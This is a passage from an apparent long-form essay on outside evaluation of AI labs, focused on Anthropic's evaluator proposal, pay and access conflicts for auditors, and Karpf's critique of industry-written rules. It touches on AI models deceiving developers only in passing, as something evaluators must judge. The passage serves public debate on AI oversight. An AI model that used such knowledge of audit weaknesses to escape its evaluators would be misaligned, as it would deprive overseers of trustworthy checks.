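These remedies helped but did not solve the problem. In 2023 the American inspection board found serious shortcomings in about 46 per cent of the audits it examined, although it doesn't choose audits entirely at random.

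The best evidence for a more radical remedy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

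Measuring smoke is easier than judging whether an AI model is deceiving its developer, and a second team might honestly disagree with the first. But the payment system would be easy to adapt to AI. Anthropic suggested pooled funding and random assignment in its June framework. The company could start now by paying into a fund without conditions and accepting whichever qualified evaluator the fund's trustees sent.

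A lab can influence an evaluator through future access as well as money. Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator may soften a report to make sure it is invited back, and says AEF-1 cannot prevent this. Only guaranteed future access would remove the temptation, for example through a contract that kept the evaluator in place for three years whatever it found.

### Should a sincere chief executive set the terms?

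Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. He expects Amodei to compromise his good intentions in predictable ways, and observes that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay selling shares.

Karpf's first objection to embedded evaluators is about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much while doing similar work beside its staff, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, their salaries will probably come from the same people who fund Anthropic. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires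 them. He thinks Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, are a closer comparison.

Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei has asked Congress for compulsory tests and outside audits. Karpf also slightly overrates bank supervision. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded her colleagues in 2012 and accused them of being too deferential to the bank. Her lawsuit over her dismissal failed, but the recordings showed supervisors hesitating to press the bank. Evaluators with a legal mandate to inspect an AI lab could be just as hesitant to challenge it.

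Karpf's central point still holds after both corrections. Costly signals reveal motives, but he already grants that Amodei's motives are good. He objects to who is making the decisions, and more proof of sincerity cannot answer that. Even a sincere chief executive sees the danger from inside his own company, and he is likely to find rules more sensible if he can live with them.

Legislators cannot exclude the labs, because the labs know things about their models that nobody else does. But legislators can ask Anthropic for evidence without letting it write the bill, provided they have public experts who can tell when a lab is wrong. The salary gap that worries Karpf makes these experts hard to recruit. Congress would have to pay government evaluators far more than it pays most officials, perhaps from fees on the labs.

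A lab can answer Karpf only by giving up control over the terms. Anthropic could let a public body choose its evaluators and decide on redactions. It could also publish its evidence and support a strong bill that others had written, without asking for amendments. This would be a real sacrifice for Anthropic, because a hostile official might use the same powers against it. The Trump administration has already taken its best models off the market for nearly three weeks. A would-be monopolist would be giving up even more, since it needs a say in the rules to exclude its rivals. But Anthropic could take back anything it had given up voluntarily. As Gyges points out, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.
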